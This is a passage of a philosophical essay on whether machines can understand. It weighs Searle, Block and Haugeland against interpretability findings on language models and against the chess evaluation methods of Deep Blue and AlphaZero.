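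Searle's instructions could be almost anything, and what they are matters more than his story suggests. If they are Block's table, he seems right that nothing in the room understands Chinese. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) instead imagine instructions that simulate a person who speaks both languages, down to every causal detail. Searle, following them by hand, would be part of a system that has that person's memories and experience of using Chinese. Nunes and Antunes conclude that the system could understand, provided that a simulated person is causally the same as a real one. Searle would deny that it is. He had considered a man who opens and shuts valves in a network of water pipes laid out like a Chinese speaker's neurons, and judged that neither the man nor the pipes understood anything, though this is much less obvious than it is for the table.

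Searle later summarized his argument in a few steps. Programs are syntactic because they specify only how to manipulate symbols by their form. Minds have semantics, or meaning. Syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, so running a program isn't sufficient for a mind. Nunes and Antunes report a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The recipe on the page isn't crumbly, but following it produces something that is. Similarly, a program stored on a disk understands nothing, but that doesn't settle whether a machine running it could understand.

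### Simulated hearts and artificial hearts

Searle thought his opponents mistook simulation for duplication. A computer model of a storm doesn't get anyone wet, and a model of a heart doesn't pump blood, even if it predicts every beat correctly. But an artificial heart does pump blood, though it contains no muscle. So calling something artificial doesn't settle whether it does the real thing. Nunes and Antunes similarly ask whether people with artificial limbs walk or only simulate walking, and these people plainly do walk.

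To judge whether a program understands or only simulates understanding, one has to decide what understanding produces. A heart moves blood, but the heart model only produces numbers about the flow, so it isn't a heart. If understanding produces explanations, predictions and answers, then the program produces the same things that understanding does. A correct translation is a translation whoever or whatever made it, and a phone's calculator really adds. Chalmers's rule is that a simulation of something can be an instance of it when being that thing depends only on how a system's parts are functionally organised, which is true of adding but not of raining.

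Searle himself thought that brains produce intentionality much as lactation produces milk and photosynthesis produces sugar. He thought a program could at most describe the process, and that a description, however detailed, would no more produce intentionality than a description of lactation would produce milk.

An artificial arm suits the functionalist's argument better than an example like lactation. An arm's job is to move things outside itself, so anyone can see whether it lifted a cup, and nobody suspects that lifting also requires something only blood could supply. But it is reasonable to expect that a machine without glands won't produce milk. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with an arm is therefore fair for chess, where anyone can see whether the machine won. Searle would reject the comparison for understanding, which he thinks is more like lactation.

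The comparison with milk also has a weakness, because we can identify milk without knowing its source and then discover that only glands make it, but nobody has identified intentionality independently of its source. Searle's claim that brains produce intentionality and programs don't therefore rests mainly on our intuitions about the Chinese room.

### A human process, or a process of the right kind

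Searle and Block both hold that the inner process matters, but they require different things of it. Searle requires causal powers equal to the brain's. Block requires only that the process be more than a lookup table, and he allows that a Martian whose thinking worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent. Mechanism-matching, which requires a human process, would exclude the Martian. A weaker requirement is that the process be of the right general kind, meaning that it is compact, rests on principles instead of a list of cases, and connects to what it represents.

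Mitchell's example of a student, from the Quanta Magazine interview, shows how different these demands are. The student has memorised a textbook problem and its solution but is lost when someone changes the problem slightly. He has a human mind and still doesn't understand the problem.

The modest demand also follows if understanding is a grasp of how things in a domain are connected, because something in the system must then correspond to those connections. A rule that yields a thousand answers must contain something the cases have in common, whereas a list of those answers need not. This reasoning does not require the system to be human. By this standard, a machine without Kasparov's feel for a position fails to understand chess only if that feel supplied the connections and nothing in the machine supplies them instead.

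### Looking for understanding inside a language model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply a standard of this sort to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train such a model to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. On a deflationary view, the model relies on shallow statistics about which words follow which, and is a practical approximation to Block's machine. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the training task doesn't determine how a model carries it out, and that researchers can now look inside the model to find out. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and ask what each would require inside a model.

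*Conceptual understanding* links the different appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It appeared when text in any of several languages named or described the bridge, and also when the input was a picture of it. A pattern for bridges or landmarks in general might do the same, so the researchers checked that the strongest activity came only with this bridge. They then set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum. When a user asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of saying that it was an AI without one. This last test matters most because a pattern could track the bridge without affecting the model's answers.

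*State-of-the-world understanding* links concepts into facts and keeps the facts up to date. The main evidence for it comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A single move can flip many discs, so the position is hard to work out from the list. The model nearly always proposed legal moves, even in a quarter of the game tree that its training had left out. The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the best probes had error rates as low as 1.7%.

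Later work weakened the objection that a complex enough probe might extract information the model never uses. A climate model contains jet streams in that sense without understanding them. Researchers found that much simpler probes succeeded when they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". And when they altered the model's internal record of the board, its moves were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

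*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers on a circle of 113, as one adds hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorised its examples and failed on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it was turning each number into an angle and using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of two angles added together. For each candidate answer c to the sum a + b, it computed scores of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which are highest when c is correct. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers score about 99.8% as high as the right one, which is too close to tell them apart reliably, so the network combined five values of k, and only the right answer scores well on all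 five.

There are 12,769 such sums, few enough to store in a table. The table and the network would always give the same answers, but they would differ in the way Block described. The size of the table is no objection here, and the network still seems to capture something about addition that the table lacks. No person uses the network's method to add hours on a clock, so it meets the demand for a compact and principled process but not for a human one.

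Beckmann and Queloz say that this small circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding. That is generous, since the circuit can't explain anything to anyone and wouldn't work on a circle of 114. They are more cautious about full-sized models, which they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel. To add 36 and 59, one of the Claude models used one mechanism that put the total somewhere near 92 and others that fixed its final digits. Such models contain sound circuits alongside memorised passages and crude shortcuts, and sometimes the shortcuts determine the output instead of the sound circuits. People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people can also notice and override them, and that people look for a few principles to cover many facts.

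The complete table of conversations that Block imagined is impossible to build, but a system could combine a partial table with some real principles. Language models can also memorise far more than people can, so an answer that would be good evidence that a student understands may be poor evidence that a model does.

### Structure as a condition of equivalence

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, includes a similar condition in a definition of functional equivalence. Zhao argues that an AI assistant that learns a person's habits of planning, writing and choosing can become part of that person's mind. To qualify, the assistant must, among other things, be functionally equivalent to the person in the relevant respect. Zhao's definition of this term is stricter than usual. It requires that the assistant's outputs be indistinguishable from the person's in blind comparison, and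 that the assistant handle new situations about as consistently as the person does. The assistant's internal representations must also have a structure that maps onto the domain. If the person finds two restaurants alike, for example, the assistant's representations should place them close together.

Zhao includes these conditions to exclude lookup tables. The condition about new situations would be enough to exclude an ordinary table, which covers only the cases someone has recorded. Block's table covers every case, so only the condition about structure excludes it.

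That condition fits badly with the rest of the theory. Zhao also assumes that every part of a mental function shows in behaviour, and measures equivalence by behavioural tests. In one example, people predict their own next-day scheduling decisions with 75% accuracy, give or take 8%, so an assistant that reaches 69% passes. A system with no relevant inner structure could reach that figure. The demand for structure is unnecessary if behaviour shows everything that matters. Otherwise, testers have to examine the system's internals, as the Othello researchers did.

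Zhao also argues, in reply to Searle, that an assistant in constant exchange with its user and surroundings has the causal connections that the robot reply requires. That may be so, but Searle's answer to the robot reply would apply unchanged to the assistant. Zhao accepts that readers who reject functionalism will reject the theory.

### Different kinds of understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) cite a survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense; 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Human understanding, in their account, rests on concepts that work as compact models of what causes what, and it needs little data. Language models appeared to rely instead on statistical correlations on a scale no person could manage. To get past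 the disagreement among researchers, they suggest that if those correlations yield equal or greater abilities, we might stop calling them shortcuts and recognise a new, non-human form of understanding. Large statistical models would do best where there are vast records and performance is what matters, and people would do best where data are scarce and the causes are clear.

The proposal appeals to anyone who accepts that Deep Blue played well but doubts that it understood chess as Kasparov did. One objection is that it only renames the dispute. Those who said that machines perform without understanding can now say that machines have a different kind of understanding, without anyone having learned anything about machines. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor give a way to evaluate it. The proposal also leaves open which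 kind of understanding is the real one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model without satisfactory internal representations may lack understanding on accounts that require a model of the world, so a critic who holds such an account will refuse to count the new kind as understanding.

In the 2026 interview, Mitchell doubted that there is any single notion of real understanding, and mentioned a philosopher who had distinguished 25 types. She and her collaborators now study separate dimensions of it. A language model may write a coherent short story and then make odd mistakes when answering questions about it, so it does well on one dimension and badly on another. She suggested that deep understanding might mean doing well on many dimensions at once.

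Dimensions that researchers can test one by one are better than a new label, because claims about a particular machine can then be shown to be wrong. But they don't explain what makes all of them dimensions of understanding. Anyone who speaks of two kinds of understanding has to explain what the two have in common, and Block's table is a good test of that explanation. If the table counts as understanding in its own way, then so does any machine that gives the right answers, and the new kind of understanding is just performance. If the table doesn't count, they have to explain what it lacks. Beckmann and Queloz's tiers are one attempt to do so.

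## The view that nothing is understood unless something is at stake

Some philosophers think that having something at stake is a condition of understanding anything, not just an aid to it. In their view, Block's table lacks something more basic than structure, because nothing matters to it, not even whether its replies are right. They would say the same of Deep Blue, and of a language model with an accurate internal map of every subject.

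The American philosopher John Haugeland gave this view its slogan when he wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) argues that the remark is still true of today's chatbots.

### Following a story

Haugeland's evidence was a handful of stories, several of which appear in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on his essay. In one, a friend of his had a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. The story is funny mostly because she was embarrassed. German has several words for "sheepish", with meanings such as simple, stupid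 or bashful, and Haugeland argued that a translator had to appreciate her embarrassment to choose the right one.

In another story, Ralph asks Lucifer why someone so brilliant and beautiful was thrown out of heaven. Lucifer has Ralph carry on praising him. After some hours Ralph gets bored and suggests that they take turns. Lucifer sighs that this was all he had said to God. He is passing off a cataclysmic betrayal as a small slip, and readers see through him because they have tried to play down their own guilt in the same way.

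To follow these stories, a reader has to recognise embarrassment, guilt and shame. Each of these is a blow to a person's sense of who she is, and only someone who cares who she is can suffer it. Haugeland concluded that only someone who cares in this way can understand the stories. Jefferson had similarly required feeling of a sonnet's author. Haugeland thought ordinary conversation was probably just as demanding as literature, so his conclusion would apply to nearly all language. If he was right, appreciation depends on motivation, because nobody can grasp why something matters unless things matter to her.

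It is doubtful that recognising embarrassment requires being able to suffer it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990), a reply to a later book by Haugeland, objects that he had not shown that a system must simulate the processes behind such involvement in order to understand it. It adds that a system that did simulate them might still lack that involvement.

One of Haugeland's own examples, a fable of Aesop's, makes the first objection plausible. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites his animals in revenge. When the farmer brings it sweets and proposes that they forget the matter, the snake replies that he will never forget his son and it will never forget its tail. Readers without children understand the farmer, and readers understand the snake though none of them has had a tail to lose.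 Haugeland could answer that everyone has lost something. But then readers need only resemble the characters distantly, and knowing enough about what loss does to people might serve as well.

Haugeland's example of the German adverb is harder to defend because it included a prediction. According to the Lancaster notes, he held that computers would need a sense of self to speak a natural language. Language models now speak many. Haugeland had also held that a reader must fit sentences into a consistent pattern, supply common sense, keep track of a whole situation as one does in a detective story, and care. Lemelin is sympathetic to Haugeland but thinks that language models now appear to do all of these except care. One of Haugeland's test sentences was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." ChatGPT explained that "it" must mean the raincoat, since a wet bathtub would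 be no clear reason to leave the raincoat there. Researchers have also conceded that language models have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that uses ambiguous pronouns like this one.

In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland distinguished his criticism of the older language programs from Searle's. He had noted that the programs did in fact fail, and had tried to explain why. To the extent that the programs' lack of concern was meant to explain these failures, that explanation has lost much of its support.

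### Caring about getting things right

Lemelin replies that caring transforms all the other abilities rather than being one more of them. Without it, he thinks, a model's handling of text "just doesn't count as reading in the first place". He contrasts this with what he calls additive views, on which a machine comes to understand when it has accumulated enough abilities, or when engineers add some special feature to the machinery it already has.

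He draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that a person's own existence is always an issue for her. She starts from a past she didn't choose, is absorbed in present business, and looks ahead to what she might become. Things make sense to her in light of all this.

Lemelin also has an argument about truth, so he isn't simply reserving the word "reading" for people. He imagines a biologist studying cell division, who has to do justice both to what she observes and to her discipline's standards for what is possible. If she cares about getting it right, she can't draw the boundaries of things wherever she likes. She has to correct her beliefs when the details contradict them, and her self-esteem and plans depend on the outcome. Understanding cells means holding one's beliefs answerable to cells, and Lemelin thinks only a being that cares can do this.

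Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher who took up Haugeland's phrase, made a similar claim in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called the calculation that computers excel at *reckoning*, and reserved *judgment* for deliberation by a being that is committed to the world it is thinking about and takes responsibility for acting well there. When its representations conflict with the world, such a being defers to the world. Suppose a laboratory reports a lethal level of potassium in a patient who is sitting up eating lunch. A good nurse is loyal to the patient rather than the number, so she suspects the sample, knowing that blood cells that burst in the tube release potassium.

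A programmer could write a rule that flags such results, and a language model might raise the doubt without one. Smith's followers would say that neither is concerned about the patient. The disagreement is about whether understanding requires only checking one's beliefs against the world and correcting them, or also minding being wrong. Minding being wrong helps explain why the nurse checks, but it is harder to see what it adds to her understanding of potassium.

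Hubert Dreyfus, who had taught Haugeland, focused on bodily skill. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he wrote that an "involved, self-moving, material body" sets people apart from machines. Computers at the time were good at logic and poor at recognising patterns, and he suspected that detached reasoning in people depends on involved bodily skill. Machines without such bodies have since become very good at recognising patterns, so that evidence for his view no longer holds.

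In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart explained more specifically how feeling contributes to learning a skill. A beginner follows rules and can blame them when things go wrong. As she improves, she notices more features than any rule covers and has to choose a plan herself, so she feels its success or failure as her own. The brothers thought that learners who accept this involvement come to see at a glance what a situation requires, while those who stay detached stop improving.

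That may well be how people become experts. But a human learner's need for feeling, like a human arm's need for blood, is no reason to think that a machine that learned another way would lack an expert's understanding.

### From need to meaning

Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger's, reached a similar view from biology in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), and Evan Thompson developed it in *Mind in Life* (2007). The argument begins with the fact that a living thing has to keep itself going. Unlike a stone, which lasts if nothing disturbs it, a cell lasts only by making its own proteins and fats, assembling them, and moving nutrients in and waste out. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production *autopoiesis*.

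Because the cell can fail at this, some things are good for it and others are bad, whether or not anyone is there to judge. Thompson then argues that these things mean something to the cell. A sugar molecule is food because of what a bacterium needs, not because of anything in the molecule's own chemistry, and the bacterium swims towards it. On this account, human understanding is a far more elaborate form of the same relation, so a system without needs lacks the basis for understanding.

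The later steps of the argument are less secure. Drought is bad for an oak, but it is doubtful that drought means anything to the oak, unless "means" only repeats that it is bad. Even if meaning began with need, it may no longer depend on it. A chemist doesn't need to be hungry to understand sugar, and the bacterium, which depends on sugar, knows no chemistry. Thompson's defenders can reply that every chemist so far has had needs of some kind. But every chess player had blood until computers began to play, so the chemists' shared needs don't show that understanding chemistry requires them.

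Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses the biological argument against the programs that companies call agents. An organism's first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. A program may choose among tasks without supervision, but it does so for a person or organisation that provided its objective, its data and the computer it runs on. Jaeger concludes that the program is a tool with no goals of its own.

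However, Jaeger also grants that well-adapted, goal-directed behaviour often results from natural selection. People got hunger and fear from evolution, and many of their other aims from parents and teachers. A woman whose father made her practise the violin may come to love it, and that love is her own. So where a goal came from doesn't settle whose it is now. Jaeger could answer that programmers, unlike evolution, have purposes for what they produce. This difference is real, but it seems to affect who benefits from the work, not whether the worker understands it.

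A goal set from outside can also organise a system's states, as the goal of winning organised Deep Blue's evaluation of chess positions. A weak pawn was bad relative to winning, as a toxin is bad relative to staying alive. This doesn't show that anything mattered to the program, and Jaeger could accept that it evaluated positions while denying that it had any concern.

He was less cautious about what programs could do. He argued that algorithms cannot deal with common sense or ambiguity because they exist in a world where everything is already well defined. The raincoat sentence counts against this argument but doesn't affect his claim about goals.

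### The tin-can robot

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, apply the biological argument to robots. Their "tin-can robot" can have any number of sensors and any range of behaviour, but it has only what they call weak embodiment, because engineers made its parts and attached them to a controller. Organisms have strong embodiment, in which the body and its control processes produce and sustain one another through metabolism. Hunger makes an animal look for food, but it also matters to the animal's body. The tin-can robot might look for a charger just as persistently, yet it would have no stake in its own survival. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that the robot doesn't understand anything, even though its behaviour is real.

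They would deny that Deep Blue really had the goal of winning. They imagine connecting a chess program to a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with each lamp's colour set by the piece on a particular square. The program runs as before, but nobody is playing chess. They infer that what a program is doing depends entirely on how people use it. But the lights would still follow the course of a good game, and a visitor who knew chess might eventually work that out. The program itself therefore accounts for some of the connection to chess, however people use it.

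Bishop and Nasuto's experimental evidence comes from a small mobile robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with living rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back motor commands. The system showed no sign of agency or understanding, which Bishop and Nasuto attribute to the lack of a whole, self-maintaining organism around the neurons. The experiment is weak evidence for that explanation, because a culture of neurons also lacks the organisation of a rat's brain.

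They also cite work by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie, which they take to prove that self-production is all or nothing. If so, a bacterium is fully self-producing, and so is a student who has failed every chemistry exam. Self-production then can't explain why some people understand chemistry and others don't, so it could be at most a necessary condition for understanding.

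Bishop and Nasuto's main thesis, though, is about consciousness, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be a given system. They say that the tin-can robot lacks understanding, agency and an inner life, but these are separate claims. A system might feel hunger and understand nothing about food, as a newborn baby presumably does. And a lack of feeling doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding, as with Turing's sonnet-writing machine.

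The same goes for the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He separates intelligence, which is mainly about doing, from consciousness, which is mainly about being, and grants that current AI systems are arguably intelligent in some ways. Someone could accept his whole argument about consciousness and still think a machine understands chess.

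One of Seth's examples resembles the blood in the arm. Researchers have found that some neurons appear to fire to clear away their own metabolic waste. Seth points out that a perfect silicon replacement for such a neuron would need a silicon metabolism too, and he uses this against a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one by one with silicon parts that work identically. This is a fair objection to the thought experiment, but a machine that produces no such waste has no need to clear it.

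### Blood or grip

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a player's passion to the blood in a human arm, which a robotic arm works without. Haugeland and his successors think concern is more like the grip. A robotic hand can grip a cup without blood, but a hand that never closes on anything isn't gripping. They think a system to which nothing matters likewise lacks part of what understanding is. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), who hold that machines lack intentions and a will, mock the opposite approach in *Why machines do not understand*. They compare it to defining flying as moving in the air, then jumping up and down and shouting that one is flying.

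Haugeland didn't apply the point to everything a machine might do. His essay gives three conditions for saying that an unfamiliar system really plays chess. An observer must be able to pick out its inputs and outputs, have a reliable way of reading them as moves, and let a sceptic play against it. Deep Blue meets all three. Chess has fixed rules, and even bottle caps can serve as pieces, so nobody has to care about anything for a move to count as a move. The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares begins only with the further claim that a machine that plays chess understands it.

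Ordinary speech doesn't clearly support Haugeland. People can naturally say, "She understood the warning perfectly and didn't care." He could reply that she cares about other things, and that his condition requires only having some concerns, not caring about everything one understands. But this makes the condition much easier to meet. If pursuing any goal counted as having a concern, the indifferent superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would meet it, and Haugeland would have no disagreement with them about that machine. To exclude it, he would have to show that pursuing a goal, even relentlessly, isn't the same as caring about it.

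### Machines that look after themselves

If the trouble with computers is that nothing is at stake for them, engineers might try to give them a stake. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, explain why a low-battery warning isn't enough. A programmer can make a phone display increasingly urgent requests for its charger, but a flat battery has no practical consequences for the phone, which works perfectly well after someone plugs it in the next day. Being able to fall apart isn't enough either, since a soufflé can collapse without having anything at stake. A thing with a stake has to act to prevent its own collapse, and that activity has to be part of how it is organised.

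They think that artificial systems could meet this standard, and that a program with no way of moving around might come closer to it than a walking, talking robot. In the 1950s the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution, and the threads needed electric current to keep growing. He supplied current when they changed in useful ways, which made them sensitive to sound even though he hadn't built in any component for hearing.

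Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, a neurologist known for studying patients with impaired emotion, proposed a more deliberate version in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Living bodies keep their temperature, chemistry and other conditions within the limits that life requires, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio suggested building robots from soft, vulnerable materials full of sensors, so that the robots would have a condition of their own to monitor and protect. They thought such a machine might acquire something like feelings, which would motivate it and give it a way to evaluate its own behaviour.

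With Hartmut Neven, they later tested a simple version in software and described it in *Need is All You Need* (2022). Their neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, and what it recognised affected its own ability to learn, so mistakes could damage it. When the experimenters kept changing which labels went with which pictures, the vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was largest when the changes came fastest. Something like a stake therefore helped in that setting, but the ordinary network learned too, as one would expect if a stake is helpful but not necessary.

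Bishop and Nasuto would probably call the vulnerable network another tin can, since its designers chose what would harm it. They leave open that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right self-producing organisation, and Jaeger expects that any truly general artificial intelligence will come out of a biological laboratory. A more hopeful essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) argues from Heidegger and Haugeland that people might in time make computers give a damn. None of them requires human flesh, so their objection is not simply that machines lack blood.

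The example of a self-regulating robot also shows how much Haugeland's view differs from the biologists'. The robot would have a stake in its own temperature, but it is hard to see how that would help it understand the story about the rat, which depends on embarrassment. Haugeland required a being that cares who it is, and neither a bacterium nor a thermostat meets that requirement. Someone who combines the two views has to explain how a need to stay alive becomes a concern with being a certain sort of person, and why nothing else could produce that concern.

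### What would count against the view

Haugeland's translator was a good test because a machine could pass it. Lemelin's version has no such test. Even if a machine correctly explained every story, including new ones, he would still say that it wasn't reading unless it cared. Bishop and Nasuto go further and describe a "zombie mouse", which by definition responds to everything just as a real mouse does but understands nothing. They propose examining a system's physical make-up instead of its behaviour. This could show whether a machine produces and maintains itself, but not whether it must do so to understand.

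People are a better source of evidence, since everyone agrees that they can understand things. If concern is part of understanding, people who lose concern should lose some understanding, and Damasio's patients are an obvious place to look. A total loss would be hard to study, because someone to whom nothing mattered would have no reason to answer questions. Partial losses are informative only if defenders of the view say beforehand which concerns are needed to understand a given subject. Haugeland did so when he claimed that a reader must be able to feel embarrassed to understand the story about the rat. A person who had never felt embarrassment but could explain the joke and choose the right German word would be evidence against his claim. Someone who claims only that a being must care about something has made no prediction about that person.

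## Whether expert machines lack a sense of value or have one in another form

Both sides have so far treated the chess machine as having no human-like sense of value, which is only partly accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that strong play doesn't require such a sense, while Haugeland's successors conclude that the machine understands nothing. Deep Blue ranked positions by thousands of considerations that came from human chess, and later programs learned from their own games how to rank positions. Language models, which learn from human writing, contain representations of emotion that affect what they do.

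### How calculation produces a sacrifice

A chess program has two main parts. Its evaluation function scores how good a position is, usually in units of a pawn, with positive scores favouring the program. Its search works through possible moves and replies. The standard way of combining them, minimax, assumes that each side will choose the move that is best for itself.

Suppose a program can choose between two moves. Move A wins a pawn and move B gives one up. The opponent has two possible replies to each.

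| Move | Score at once | Scores after the replies | Score after the worst reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +1.0 or −3.0 | −3.0 |
| B | −1.0 | +0.5 or +2.0 | +0.5 |

A program that judged the moves without considering replies would play A. A program that looks one reply further scores A at −3.0, because the opponent can choose the reply that leads to that score, perhaps by trapping the piece that took the pawn. It scores B at +0.5, the lowest score the opponent can force. It plays B because max(min(1.0, −3.0), min(0.5, 2.0)) = 0.5.

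A chess program can sacrifice a pawn even though its evaluation function rates the resulting position as bad and would give it the same rating again. The program plays the move because it finds, through search, that the bad position leads to good ones. Deep Blue's pawn push in 1996 came about in the same way, except that the sequence of moves was much longer.

The example also shows why search cannot completely replace evaluation. The scores after the replies also come from the evaluation function, and search only carries them back to the move under consideration. The rules of chess supply scores only for finished games, and in most positions the end is too far away for search to reach. Without an evaluation function, the program would have no basis for choosing B over A unless search found a forced checkmate or draw.

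Looking far ahead takes a lot of computation. If each position has about 30 legal moves, looking 12 moves ahead, six for each side, means considering about 5 × 10^17 lines, which would take more than a century at Deep Blue's speed. Programs avoid most of this work by alpha-beta pruning. If the program in the example examines B first, it establishes that it can get at least +0.5. Once it finds the −3.0 reply to A, it can reject A without examining the other reply. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built Deep Blue, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that a three-minute search generally reached a depth of about 12 moves, and went much deeper in lines where one side's moves forced the other's.

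### Was Deep Blue's evaluator "dumb"?

The accounts by Deep Blue's builders do not support the claims in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that the machine examined two billion positions a second or that its evaluator was "dumb".

Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. At full speed, they would have reached at most about 1.2 billion together. In practice the machine was much slower, because it is hard to keep so many chips usefully busy. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, put the sustained speed at about 200 million, roughly a fifth of the potential peak, in the slides of his talk *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. Campbell and colleagues give more precise figures of about 100 million for tactical positions and close to 200 million for quiet ones, with an average of 126 million in the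 longer searches of the 1997 match. The supplement's figure is therefore at least ten times too high. Any of these speeds is far beyond a human player, so the error matters mainly because it makes search look even more dominant than it was.

The word "dumb" is the more serious problem. Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, gave each a value and, in essence, added the values up. Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others depended on more context. To value a rook on a file (a column of the board), the chip checked whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, what protected or blocked it, whether one of its own pawns was in the way, how many rooks it had there and how central the file was. These possibilities made 192 combinations for each side, each with its own value.

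The chip also treated a pawn as half transparent if it could capture an enemy pawn, because the capture might open the file for a rook behind it. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, the game in which Kasparov thought the machine had shown a human sense of danger.

Other features covered things that Kasparov had said in 1996 a computer couldn't take into account. The 1997 chip had tables for weaknesses in the pawn structure and for how well pawns sheltered the king. It reduced the weight of king safety as pieces left the board, which made Deep Blue more likely to exchange pieces when its own king was less safe than its opponent's, as a cautious human player would.

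After losing the 1996 match, the team decided the search was good enough. They spent the vast majority of the time before the rematch designing and tuning a new evaluation function, with grandmaster Joel Benjamin as consultant. Some of the new features addressed particular problems in the games Kasparov had won. Grandmaster Michael Rohde, who had criticised the machine's evaluation in 1996, then lost a two-game match to a version with only 24 chips.

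The team also more than doubled the number of chips between the two matches, so the results don't show how much the new evaluator contributed. But Hsu had doubted that speed alone would be enough, because grandmasters in a serious match learn a computer's weaknesses and exploit them. He wanted to put every evaluation term from the chess books on the chip.

Calling Deep Blue "dumb" is fair in one respect, because its evaluator added up values that people had mostly set by hand, and modern programs judge positions much better. But in the paper that Yudkowsky and Soares cite for the machine's design, its builders list "a complex evaluation function" among the reasons for their success. Deep Blue shows that a machine can beat the world champion without his feel for a position, but not that it can do so without an elaborate way of judging positions. In this respect it is more like the lionfish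 robot, which has a circulating fluid, than the robotic arm, which has no blood.

Ford and Hayes (1997), in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, came close to this conclusion in the year of the rematch. They pointed out that human players also look ahead and evaluate what they find, and called the differences between Deep Blue and Kasparov "more quantitative than qualitative". They also thought Deep Blue's speed had made Kasparov's talent for recognising meaningful patterns unnecessary, but the year the team spent on pattern values suggests that speed had only made it less necessary.

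A critic can reply that these values belonged to Benjamin and to chess writers, just as the good sense in Block's table of conversations belonged to its programmers. The critic has a point, since Deep Blue even gave bonuses to moves that human annotators had marked with an exclamation mark when it left its prepared openings. But unlike Block's table, the evaluation function applied general considerations to positions nobody had ever seen. The next generation of programs did not need human experts to supply those considerations.

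### Values learned from wins and losses

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess. It started with only the rules and played against itself, at first with random moves. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a number *v*, its forecast of the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

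After a game, training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)², where *z* is the actual result and *v* is the network's forecast. For a forecast of 0.4, the error is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96 if the player lost and (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 if the player won. AlphaZero is trained this way without being given piece values, such as a queen being worth more than a pawn. Another part of the training pushes the move probabilities towards the moves that search favoured, so the network gradually learns to propose at once moves that the program first had to find by calculation.

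AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional program of the time, which used an evaluation function that experts had built by hand. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Some chess programmers complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. But in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its evaluation function, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls a later version the strongest chess engine.

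AlphaZero's *v* is an evaluation in the plain sense that it ranks positions as better or worse for winning. It is also closer than Deep Blue's list of features to what Kasparov meant by intuition, because it is a quick assessment of the whole position, learned from experience and produced without stated reasons. Kasparov was therefore right that such a faculty is worth having, but wrong to suppose that machines couldn't acquire it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in a footnote that modern networks probably have a sense like Kasparov's for loose pawns.

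### Chess with the search removed

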